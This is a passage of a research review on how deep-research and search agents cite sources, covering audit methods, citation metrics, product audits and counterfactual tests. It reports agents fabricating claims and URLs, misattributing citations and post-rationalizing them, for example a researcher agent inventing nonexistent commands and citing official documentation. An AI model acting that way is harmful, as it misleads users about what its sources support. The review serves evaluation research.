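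Two language models proposed likely errors, and two human experts checked these against the full trajectory and could revise or add labels. At least one error appeared in 67.7% of all trajectories and in 36.9% of those that ended in a correct answer. The agents retrieved information often and made relatively few errors doing so, but their error rates were much higher when they made decisions and finalised the answer. This broadly fits the results for Search-R1 and ReSearch, which search sensibly but use what they find less well. However, the categories differ, and these agents ran on general commercial models, so the study can't isolate the effect of training them to search.

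Each of the seven experts spent more than 300 hours labelling, an average of at least 45 minutes of expert time per trajectory. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether language models could do the job, using 1,000 trajectories with verified errors. They scored each model by F1, which here combines the share of flagged spans that were errors with the share of errors the model flagged. GPT-5.4, reading the whole record without further help, scored 33.9 out of 100 and identified the first error in 14.9% of trajectories.

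The researchers' own auditing method, DRIFT, did better by following claims through the record:

1. It lists the claims that matter to the answer, with the place where the agent introduced each one and the later spans that reuse it.
2. It looks in the trajectory for evidence, and rates the support for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting.
3. It marks the spans where the agent treats an unsupported or contradicted claim as settled.

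The best DRIFT result was an F1 of 54.9, with a Claude Sonnet model. That setup found the first error in 24.1% of trajectories overall, but in only 12% of the harder ones. A judge that agrees well with a person on a single pair of texts may therefore still be unable to audit a long investigation.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, worked at a finer scale, breaking each trajectory into single claims and single planned actions. They studied the deep research products of Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok, and an open-source agent from Salesforce. Because the commercial products generally do not supply structured logs at reasonable cost, the researchers reconstructed each trajectory from what the web interface displayed.

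To check a claim, their software finds the five most relevant chunks of the retrieved documents. For a cited claim in the final report, it searches the cited documents first. If a small entailment model is more than 99% confident that a chunk supports the claim, the claim counts as supported. Otherwise, an LLM judge decides. A claim is "misattributed" if the cited documents do not support it but another retrieved document does, and normally "fabricated" if nothing retrieved supports it.

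The share of claims that were fabricated ranged from 9.8% for Perplexity to 15.1% for Grok. Another 7.5% to 21.4% were misattributed. Together, these made up about 22% of claims for Gemini, OpenAI and Perplexity, 23% for Qwen, 28% for Grok and 32% for Salesforce.

In the same study, the five agents whose plans were visible based 0.2% to 1.8% of their planned actions on an earlier false or unsupported claim. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to later errors occurred in the first third of the trajectory.

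The agents also tended to use far fewer chunks from their later searches than from their first ones, even where the later results were more relevant. Scores for underusing relevant evidence ranged from 0.10 for Salesforce to 0.48 for Grok, on a scale where 1 is the worst. Zhan and colleagues suggest that Salesforce may score well because it retrieves less and so has less to overlook.

These figures come from a stress test, not ordinary use. Of the 100 queries, 75 are the ones on which two other research agents hallucinated most, and the researchers altered the other 25 to make them unanswerable. *AgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for tracing an agent's hallucination to the step responsible, also favors hard cases, leaving out every trajectory on which four LLM judges fully agreed.

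The claim checker performed well on existing tests, with 95.2% accuracy on FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, and 87.3% on a set of scientific claims. The rest of the system needed more work. Two annotators reviewed 20 trajectories and found discrepancies in 71% of the roughly 8,800 claims and actions they contained. After three rounds of prompt changes, the figure was about 4%. The researchers appear to have used the same 20 trajectories to revise the prompts and to measure the improvement, so the error rate on new trajectories could be higher.

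### Why a consistent record can still mislead

When the agent answered "Halmby" from memory, it produced the same transcript as in the sound run. The run from memory therefore passes all three of Xu and colleagues' checks, and even a more capable judge could not tell the two runs apart.

Whole-trajectory audits have the same limitation. Zhan and colleagues let their checker accept an intermediate claim as a reasonable inference or common knowledge when no document supports it. This is sensible for finding false statements, but a claim recalled from training can pass. They note that their method locates errors in the agent's workflow but does not identify what caused them inside the model.

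*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* reports a case in which adding a hint to a question changed a model's answer, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned the hint. The trace looked just like genuine reasoning. The researchers knew that the hint mattered only because they had also run the question without it.

The same kind of comparison can show how little a search agent's behaviour depends on its evidence. *EchoSpec* compared how often agents declined to answer with the primary evidence available and after it was deleted. Every model declined only 5–10 percentage points more often without the evidence. Many of the answers given without it could still have come with coherent reasoning about the remaining pages.

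Guo and colleagues call reasoning evidence-driven if what the agent retrieves can change what it does next. A single transcript shows only what the agent did with the pages it received, so testing for this requires a second run with different pages, as in *Bridge Evidence*, or at least a calculation of what the model would have written without the original pages.

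## Checking whether cited sources support the claims, and where citation errors arise

Researchers can check citation correctness with only the finished report and the pages it cites, so they can also test commercial products whose developers keep the rest of the trajectory private. The check can't establish citation faithfulness, because a model that writes "Varnholt was born in Halmby" from memory and then cites her biography will pass.

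### The standard procedure

Most versions of the check have four steps:

1. Split the report into claims, usually one per sentence, and match each claim with its citations.
2. Leave out the claims that don't need a citation.
3. Fetch the text of the cited sources.
4. Ask a judge, usually a language model, whether the text supports the claim.

Matching claims with citations is hard because agents often put a single citation at the end of a passage. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies such a citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to decide which nearby citations belong to each sentence. The first method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can penalize a cited page for failing to support a sentence that no reader would expect it to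 cover.

Hirsch and colleagues exempt introductions, transitions, summaries, and inferences drawn from earlier statements. These exemptions are sensible, though a faulty inference can do as much damage as a factual error.

Source pages can be hard to retrieve because they change, disappear or sit behind paywalls. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this problem by using the run's log, which contains the text the agent received. Researchers without the log have to download the pages again and decide how to treat failed downloads. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, instructs its judge not to count a failed download as a contradiction.

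The judge also needs a rule for partial support. The instructions for *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, include the example of a claim that A launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, with a source that mentions only the launch. Under *CompareDR*'s instructions, this is partial support. Hirsch and colleagues define support more loosely, calling a statement "fully supported" if the documents contain most of its information. A judge who took that literally could pass a sentence with one invented detail and five real ones.

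### Recall and precision

*Citation recall* is the share of claims that their cited sources support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help to support a claim. *Wyvern* (2026), a paper on generating multimodal reports, gives the usual formulas. Suppose that a report makes $N$ claims, that $R_i$ is the set of sources cited for claim $c_i$, and that $f(c_i, R_i)$ is 1 if those sources together support the claim and 0 otherwise. Then

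$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} f(c_i, R_i)$$

Citation precision is the fraction of citations that meet two conditions. First, the claim's sources together support the claim. Second, either the citation supports the claim alone, or the other sources don't support the claim without it.

Take an invented report on Edda Varnholt that makes four claims:

| Claim | Sources cited | Supported | Citations that count |
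|---|---|---|---|
| Varnholt was born in Halmby | Biography; page on Korsund's harbour | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The architect of the Orrin Street Library opened her first office in Korsund | Local history page; biography | Yes, by the two together | 2 of 2 |
| The library opened in 1931 | Biography | No | 0 of 1 |
| Varnholt won a national prize | None | No | None |

Recall is 2/4, or 0.5, and precision is 3/5, or 0.6. The uncited claim about the prize lowers only recall, while the page on the harbour lowers only precision.

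Other papers use different names and sometimes measure different quantities. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of research products, calls the share of citations whose source supports the statement "citation accuracy". It also measures "citation thoroughness", the share of all possible accurate citations that the report includes. In the paper's worked example, four of seven citations are accurate, and the collected sources allow ten accurate citations, so accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10. A report can score low on thoroughness just because it cites only one of several sources that support the same statement.

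"Recall" can also mean the share of a fixed list of relevant documents, the gold evidence, that a report cites. *ReportBench* (2025) uses it this way for agents that write academic surveys. OpenAI Deep Research cited 3.3% of the listed works and Gemini Deep Research 3.6%. Although both agents missed nearly all of the list, the sources they did cite matched most of their cited statements (78.87% for OpenAI and 72.94% for Gemini).

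### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

Onweller and colleagues had 14 language models search the web and write cited reports. They scored each citation on whether the link works, whether the page is about the claim's topic, and whether it supports the claim's specific facts. They tested the links with web requests and used LLM judges for the other two scores.

The paper calls the last score "factual accuracy", but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim. A claim fails if the page contradicts it, omits it or leaves it uncertain, even if the claim is true. A false claim passes if the page contains the same error.

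| Model | Runs that produced valid citations | Working links | Relevant pages | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
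| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

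The eleven commercial models nearly always link to a working page, and usually to one on the right topic, but the page supports the specific facts it is cited for only 39–77% of the time. A reader who opens a link and glances at the headline would have little reason to suspect a problem.

The check is strict partly because it judges each page separately. The claim about the architect's first office in Korsund would fail twice, even though its two sources support it together. The check also extends a citation back over a whole passage, which creates pairs that are likely to fail. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50–100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

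The samples may also be smaller than the 130 queries the paper describes, which come from BrowseComp and *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of research tasks. Every success rate in the table is a multiple of one thirtieth, and some, such as 83.3%, can't come from 130 queries. If each model answered 30 queries, the row for Pixtral Large is based on five reports.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two of the models. The table gives the percentage of facts supported.

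| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6 | 45.9 | 43.0 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 37.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 | 74.4 | 69.2 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 58.7 | 57.9 |

Support for the cited claims fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 42. Link validity and page relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model that has read more pages is more likely to mix up what each one contains.

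This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. An agent that searches more may also write more sentences that combine several pages, which this check penalises. The paper doesn't state how many reports or citations each figure is based on, and the figures are consistent with small samples. At 50 calls, for example, Claude's three scores of 98.0%, 98.0% and 61.2% match 48, 48 and 30 passes out of 49. Both models show the downward trend, but a single bad report could account for a drop like GPT-5.4's last one.

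The paper also doesn't say whether any of the 14 models were trained with reinforcement learning on search. So its results, which come from giving the models a prompt and a search tool, can't show how such training affects citations.

### Audits of products in everyday use

Some commercial products score much higher on other checks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists scores from *DeepResearch Bench*'s citation check ranging from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The Claude models in Onweller and colleagues' test scored 52–77%, but the models, tasks and standards all differ, so the gap doesn't show that citations have become worse.

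The same paper reports that 3–13% of the URLs cited by commercial models and research agents were fabricated, and argues that support scores therefore overestimate reliability. This is true of scores that leave out pages the checker can't fetch, but scores that count missing pages as failures already account for fabricated URLs.

A citation can point to a real source that is the wrong one for the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers that three open models gave when answering unsolved biomedical questions. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. In law, *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of citation error: the cited law or case may not exist, the report may misdescribe it, or it may not apply to the claim.

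Google's AI Overviews, the short answers above its search results, are simpler than research agents but reach far more people. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit that the company Oumi ran at the request of the New York Times. Oumi entered factual questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test set, and compared each sentence of the overviews with the text fragments it cited. Of 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3, 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Of the individual claims, 67% were supported.

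*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, reports that Google, when asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, answered 1987 instead of 1986. One of its three links was to a Facebook post that didn't give the opening date, and another was to a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In a different case, Google cited the right page but misreported it, linking to a list of inductees that included Yo-Yo Ma while stating that there was no record of his induction.

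The article also reports that the share of correct answers containing unsupported material rose from 37% to 56% after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Webb's breakdown shows that these percentages were calculated out of all answers, including incorrect ones. Among correct answers alone, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. The comparison covers only the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews from both versions.

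Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The errors could affect the accuracy figure, but not the support figure, which doesn't depend on the reference answers. A more serious limitation is that Oumi compared claims only with the cited fragments. Google may have used other text from the same pages, or sources it didn't list. Oumi also has a commercial interest, since it sells tools for building models like the one it used to judge the claims.

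In a study the BBC led for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers (EBU, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*, 2025).

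In an earlier test, the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. This is an unusual way to use such tools, but it shows that some of them invent an address instead of leaving it out.

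OpenAI has acknowledged using reinforcement learning for Deep Research, but the accounts of the Google audit and the two journalism studies don't say whether the products they cover were trained to search this way.

### How much of each source the model sees

A model may cite badly because it has seen too little of the page. Chaganti (2026) tested this in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* with Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Chaganti turned the titles and abstracts of 63 recent research papers into questions and had the model write a cited brief on each. The gold evidence for a question was the set of works the original paper cited, 17.7 on average. All of these works were in the document collection, so the model could miss one only if the search engine didn't find it or the model didn't cite it.

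The experiment varied how much of each source the model received, from 400 to 1,500 characters, and whether the sources were the gold papers or the search engine's results. An entailment model then checked whether each cited source supported the claim it was cited for.

Showing 1,500 characters instead of 400 raised the share of supported claims from 0.45 to 0.58 with retrieved sources and from 0.37 to 0.58 with gold papers. Most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters. The shorter excerpts contain little beyond the title and abstract, so the model may have benefited from seeing the body of the paper rather than from the extra length itself.

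Showing the model more of each source did not help it cite papers that the search had missed. The search engine found 43% of the gold papers, and the model cited more than 90% of those, so it cited about 40% of all gold papers regardless of how much of each source it saw. Chaganti multiplies this share by the share of supported claims to get "trustworthy coverage", which reached only 0.22 with retrieved sources.

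These scores also leave out sentences without citations, which made up 54% of the brief at 1,500 characters per retrieved source. If every sentence needed a citation, only about 27% would have one that supports it.

In a separate test with shorter briefs, Chaganti tried to repair the draft by dropping unsupported claims, rewriting them or changing their citations. Each method raised support from 0.44 to 0.66–0.69 but lowered the share of gold papers cited from 0.39 to 0.27–0.30. A support score can therefore improve because the model cites less of the evidence.

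A second automatic judge agreed with the first on 74.9% of 9,226 claims and found a similar gain from longer excerpts. Nobody compared either judge with human labels on these briefs. Chaganti used the model without further training and doesn't report any reinforcement learning on search.

### Testing one agent against its own inputs

Many research systems consist of several agents that pass text to one another. A searcher summarizes the search results, a researcher turns the summary into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. At any handover, a claim can lose its source or pick up a detail that no source contains. A check of the final report detects the error but can't show which handover introduced it.

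Hirsch and colleagues therefore test each agent separately. They assume that its inputs are correct and ask whether it passed them on faithfully, with the right citations. Suppose the orchestrator receives three notes about Varnholt. One cites the biography for her birth in Halmby, another cites the local history page for her design of the Orrin Street Library, and the last, without a citation, states that she studied in Korsund. The test puts each sentence the orchestrator writes through the following steps:

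1. A language model copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence. If these passages do not fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*. "Varnholt was born in Halmby in 1894" would fail here, because no note gives the year.
2. The test discards passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*, as when the orchestrator repeats that Varnholt studied in Korsund.
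3. A language model finds the citations that belong to the sentence. If there are none, the error is an *uncited output*. "Varnholt was born in Halmby" would fail if the orchestrator had dropped the biography.
4. The test keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence also carries. If these don't support it, the error is *insufficient citations*. "Varnholt, a native of Halmby, designed the Orrin Street Library" would fail if it cited only the biography.

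A sentence passes if it gets through all four steps. "Hallucination" here means that the agent's inputs don't fully support the sentence, even if it is true.

### Error rates in three open systems

Hirsch and colleagues applied the test to Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on the *DeepResearch Bench* leaderboard. They ran 20 tasks and checked 110 to 200 sentences or snippets per agent.

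| System | Agent | Model or service | Share with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries of several pages | Tavily | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, snippets | Tavily | 3.8% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter, which drafts the chapters | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
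| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries of single pages | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, snippets | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries of single pages | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |

Agents that handle one document at a time make the fewest mistakes. MS-Agent's searcher is almost always right, even though it runs on the smallest of the system's three models, while AI-Q's searcher often makes mistakes when it summarises several pages together. The two searchers use different models, so the number of pages may not fully explain the difference.

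The kind of mistake also varies by agent. Hallucinations make up 79% of the mistakes made by AI-Q's researcher, 31% of those made by its orchestrator, and none of those made by MS-Agent's orchestrator. In both systems, the orchestrator runs on a stronger model than the researcher. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and hallucinations make up most of each agent's mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues think model strength explains the pattern, but they didn't test this by swapping models within a system.

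None of these figures measures the effect of training an agent to search. Hirsch and colleagues don't report that AI-Q, MS-Agent or TrajectoryKit, or the models inside them, were trained on search with reinforcement learning.

### Tracing errors back from the final report

Because an agent's mistake matters to the reader only if it reaches the report, Hirsch and colleagues also work backwards from the final text. For each sentence that fails the citation recall check, they test the agent that wrote it. If that agent introduced an error, they attribute the failure to it and stop. Otherwise, they follow the supporting passages to the agents that produced them and repeat the test until they find an error or reach the original document. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

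In AI-Q, the orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of the errors, the researcher for 14.8% and the searcher for 0.4%. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator accounted for 52.6% and the reporter for the rest. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator accounted for all of the errors.

AI-Q's orchestrator has an 84.7% share of the errors, although it makes mistakes much less often than the researcher. One reason is that the orchestrator writes the report, while much of what the researcher writes is left out. Another is that the tests check the orchestrator first and stop if they find an error there. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the tests record only the dropped citation. The 84.7% therefore counts sentences in which the orchestrator made an error, some of which may already have been wrong when they reached it.

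About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors involved citations. In one case, a researcher's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter, and the orchestrator dropped the citation when it paraphrased the note. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cite the codes of internal notes that a reader can't open, which the check counts as missing citations. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors in the final report were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that doesn't contain it.

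Errors that start earlier can be harder for a reader to notice. In AI-Q, a researcher agent invented a procedure for scheduling Google's cloud servers, including commands that don't exist, and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague remark about scheduled limits and kept the citation. The orchestrator passed the test because its sentence was faithful to the researcher's note, but the vaguer wording made the invented procedure look more reasonable.

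Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues separately tested two changes to AI-Q on all 50 English tasks in *DeepResearch Bench*. The first replaces the researcher's notes with the raw snippets from the pages they cite. The second adds a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions that forbids it to use information without citations.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
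| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction about uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Each change raised recall by about 5 percentage points but had no real effect on the report quality score. But the standard errors of the recall figures are 3 to 4 points, so the gain is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in each figure. All three versions answered the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could have given a clearer result, but the paper doesn't include one.

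The instruction also reduced uncited outputs from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. Citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, because sentences with incomplete citations or uncited inputs made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

To validate the test, graduate students classified 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two of them labelled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The automatic verdict matched the final label for 76% of the sentences (kappa 0.62), though the true rate could plausibly be between about 63% and 86%. The choice of supporting passages determines where the trace goes next. On this, the students matched the software for 75% of the relevant sentences. Nobody validated the test on MS-Agent or TrajectoryKit, and the diagnosis of all three systems is based on the same 20 tasks.

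Comparing an agent's output with its inputs can sometimes show that a claim did not come from them. One AI-Q sentence about a Japanese study of food safety made two points that the orchestrator's inputs didn't support. Hirsch and colleagues note that the cited web page discusses some of this material, and suggest that the model was already familiar with it. An ordinary citation check would accept whatever the page supports, but the test against the inputs counts the sentence as a hallucination. If a researcher's note had contained the same points with the same citation, the sentence would have passed both checks, even if the orchestrator had written it from memory.

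## Testing whether the cited source influenced the answer

Checking whether a source supports an answer can't detect that the answer was written from memory, so researchers test a source's influence by changing the source. They have planted words in pages, replaced facts, and reformatted or removed pages, then looked for changes in the answer or its citations.

### Planting a claim in the wrong page

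In 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model cites a page for what it states or only because the right words appear in it. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, and a search engine supplied five Wikipedia passages for each. The test had four steps:

1. The model answered the question and cited passages for individual statements.
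2. The researchers copied one cited statement, on average two to four tokens long (tokens are words or parts of words), and added it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage available.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that statement.

For a question about the biggest penguin, the copied statement might be "Emperor penguin". A passage about something else still doesn't show which penguin is biggest after those two words are added, so the model has no good reason to cite it. Wallat and colleagues treat such a citation as a sign of post-rationalization.

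The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked it at random, 57% when it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The paper concludes that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is the highest of three conditions and comes from a test that planted phrases in pages, so it doesn't measure how often everyday citations are post-rationalized. The original statement reappeared in only 63–70% of the new answers, and the 12% figure is calculated from those cases alone (116 of 936). If the 57% was calculated the same way, the model cited the altered passage in about 36–40% of all trials in that condition.

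The result also does not show that the answers came from memory. The model may have taken the answer from the right passage and then chosen which passage to cite by matching words. Cohere's procedure could encourage this, because the model first writes its answer without citations and then writes it again with them. The model can also cite several passages for one statement, so it may have cited the altered passage alongside a correct one rather than in place of it.

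Wallat and colleagues call their analysis limited and ask for tests on more models. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) nevertheless repeats the figure as a finding about "current" systems, which it says generate answers from memory and justify them afterwards. The experiment covered one model from 2024 that didn't run its own searches, so it can't establish a rate for today's research agents.

### The same test on agents trained with reinforcement learning

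Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Search-R1, ReSearch and a similar agent, R-Search. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which all three were trained with reinforcement learning. Each model received the same five passages, could not search, and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The researchers then inserted four consecutive words from a cited sentence into a passage that the answer had not cited.

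They also added a control that the original test lacked, in which the model sees the same passages without the planted words. This shows how often it would have cited the passage anyway. In the main version of the test, the control rate is zero by design, because the researchers plant words only in passages that the model's first answer didn't cite. The model always chooses its most probable next word, so without the planted words it repeats that answer.

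The control matters more for passages that the model has already cited for another sentence. If the test counts a citation anywhere in the answer, the base model cites 100% of these passages without planting, because the researchers selected passages it had cited. It cites 79–90% of them after planting, which could be mistaken for widespread post-rationalization without the control. Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations for the planted statement, which should protect their 55% figure from this error.

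The table shows how often the citation moved to the passage with the planted words. The first three sets of questions use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

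Reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the citations. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3 percentage points worse than the base model on RAGTruth. The lack of improvement is unsurprising because the rewards don't depend on citations, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more.

These rates are much lower than 57%, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. In the newer test, each sentence can have only one citation, so a citation to the planted passage has to replace the original. Khan and Bhuyan also count every trial, whether or not the planted words reappear in the answer. The models and instructions differ too.

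The agents were also working in an unfamiliar format, which seems to have affected them. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the base model. In *EchoSpec*, where the agents could search, Search-R1 declined to answer less often than its base model. An agent that would normally search again may decline when it can't, so its citations could also differ when it runs its own searches.

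One published example shows how hard the test is to interpret. The base model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still available.

The model didn't need the cartoon summary to produce its answer. But the summary already mentioned the Joker, so with the added words, it arguably supports the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages may just be following instructions when it cites a passage that now contains the claim. They did not check by hand how many of their cases fit this explanation.

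### Removing one document at a time

Planting words tests what attracts a citation. To test whether a document affected the answer, researchers can remove it. If $D$ is the full set of documents, the effect of document $d_i$ is

$$\text{effect}(d_i) = P(\text{answer} \mid D) - P(\text{answer} \mid D \text{ without } d_i)$$

Suppose an agent answers that Edda Varnholt was born in Halmby with probability 0.9 when it has her biography and 0.2 when it doesn't. The biography's effect is then 0.7. The remaining 0.2 comes from the agent's memory, its guesses and the other documents.

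The measure fails when two pages contain the same fact. Suppose the question is when the Orrin Street Library opened, and a local history page and a newspaper article both give 1931.

| Pages available | Probability of answering "1931" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 |
| Local history page only | 0.9 |
| Newspaper article only | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.2 |

Removing either page alone leaves the probability at 0.9, but removing both lowers it to 0.2, so the answer depends on having at least one of them. A researcher who removed one page at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent used neither, and that a citation to either was unfaithful. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap, so such cases are probably common.

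Removing every page that states the fact avoids this mistake, but doesn't show how much each page contributed. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages each page's effect over every order in which the pages could be added. Whichever comes first, the local history page or the newspaper article, raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, and the other adds nothing. Each page's average effect is therefore 0.35, half of the joint effect of 0.7.

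This equal split follows from a general rule, described in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), that documents receive equal value if they always contribute equally. However, the calculation requires a probability for every subset of the documents. Five documents have 32 subsets, but 30 have more than a billion. *MaxShapley* (2025) needs much less computation because it scores the sources first and then calculates the shares from those scores, without sampling subsets. The result then depends on how well the scores reflect what the model used.

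Even an exact Shapley value doesn't show which source the agent used in a particular run. The agent may have taken the date from the newspaper article and ignored the local history page, but both sources would still get 0.35 because either one alone would have been enough.

### When the agent can search again

Removing a document early in a run can change everything the agent does afterwards, and the replays in *Bridge Evidence* capture these changes. The researchers prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search and did not train it with reinforcement learning. The agent could search up to four times and saw up to ten documents after each search.

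In one run, the agent had to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. Its first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent then searched for her name and found the party in another passage. The first passage influenced the answer because the agent needed the name for its second search, but it did not support the answer.

Deleting a page can also leave the answer unchanged even though the agent used that page in its original run, because the agent may run another search and find the same fact elsewhere. *Bridge Evidence* partly accounts for this by counting extra turns as an effect of the deletion.

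The median effect of deleting a document was zero on the answer, the quality of the next query, and the number of turns. Even documents with useful content were often unnecessary. In 770 observations, a document improved the answer of a separate model that read it alone, but in 508 of these, deleting the document did not make the agent's run worse overall. The paper's explanation is that the agent had already found the fact or knew it from training.

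The paper also reports that 35.7% of the documents the agent read were of no apparent use to the separate model but helped the agent. The researchers acknowledge that this is almost exactly the share expected if the two measures are unrelated (35.6%), so it adds little evidence beyond the near-zero correlation between them.

Another reason to doubt that all these documents helped is that deleting a document slightly improved the final answer on average, by about 0.02 in F1. Any edit to what an agent reads can change its later steps, and when the answer happens to get worse as a result, the method counts the deleted document as helpful. The paper doesn't report a control that replaces each document with an irrelevant one, which would show how often this happens.

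Researchers can remove the cited source, keep the other earlier steps fixed, and let the model rewrite only its answer. This keeps later searches from changing, but the agent's recorded thoughts may still contain the fact. If the agent wrote "the biography gives Halmby as her birthplace", it can still answer "Halmby" after the biography is removed.

In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this by deleting all the retrieved text but leaving the agent's reasoning in place. In a separate check, they deleted the reasoning too, to see whether leaving it in had affected the results. The two versions agreed at least 93% of the time on whether the answer changed. This suggests that leftover reasoning was a minor problem in their tests, which used short factual questions and models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

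### When two pages support the same fact

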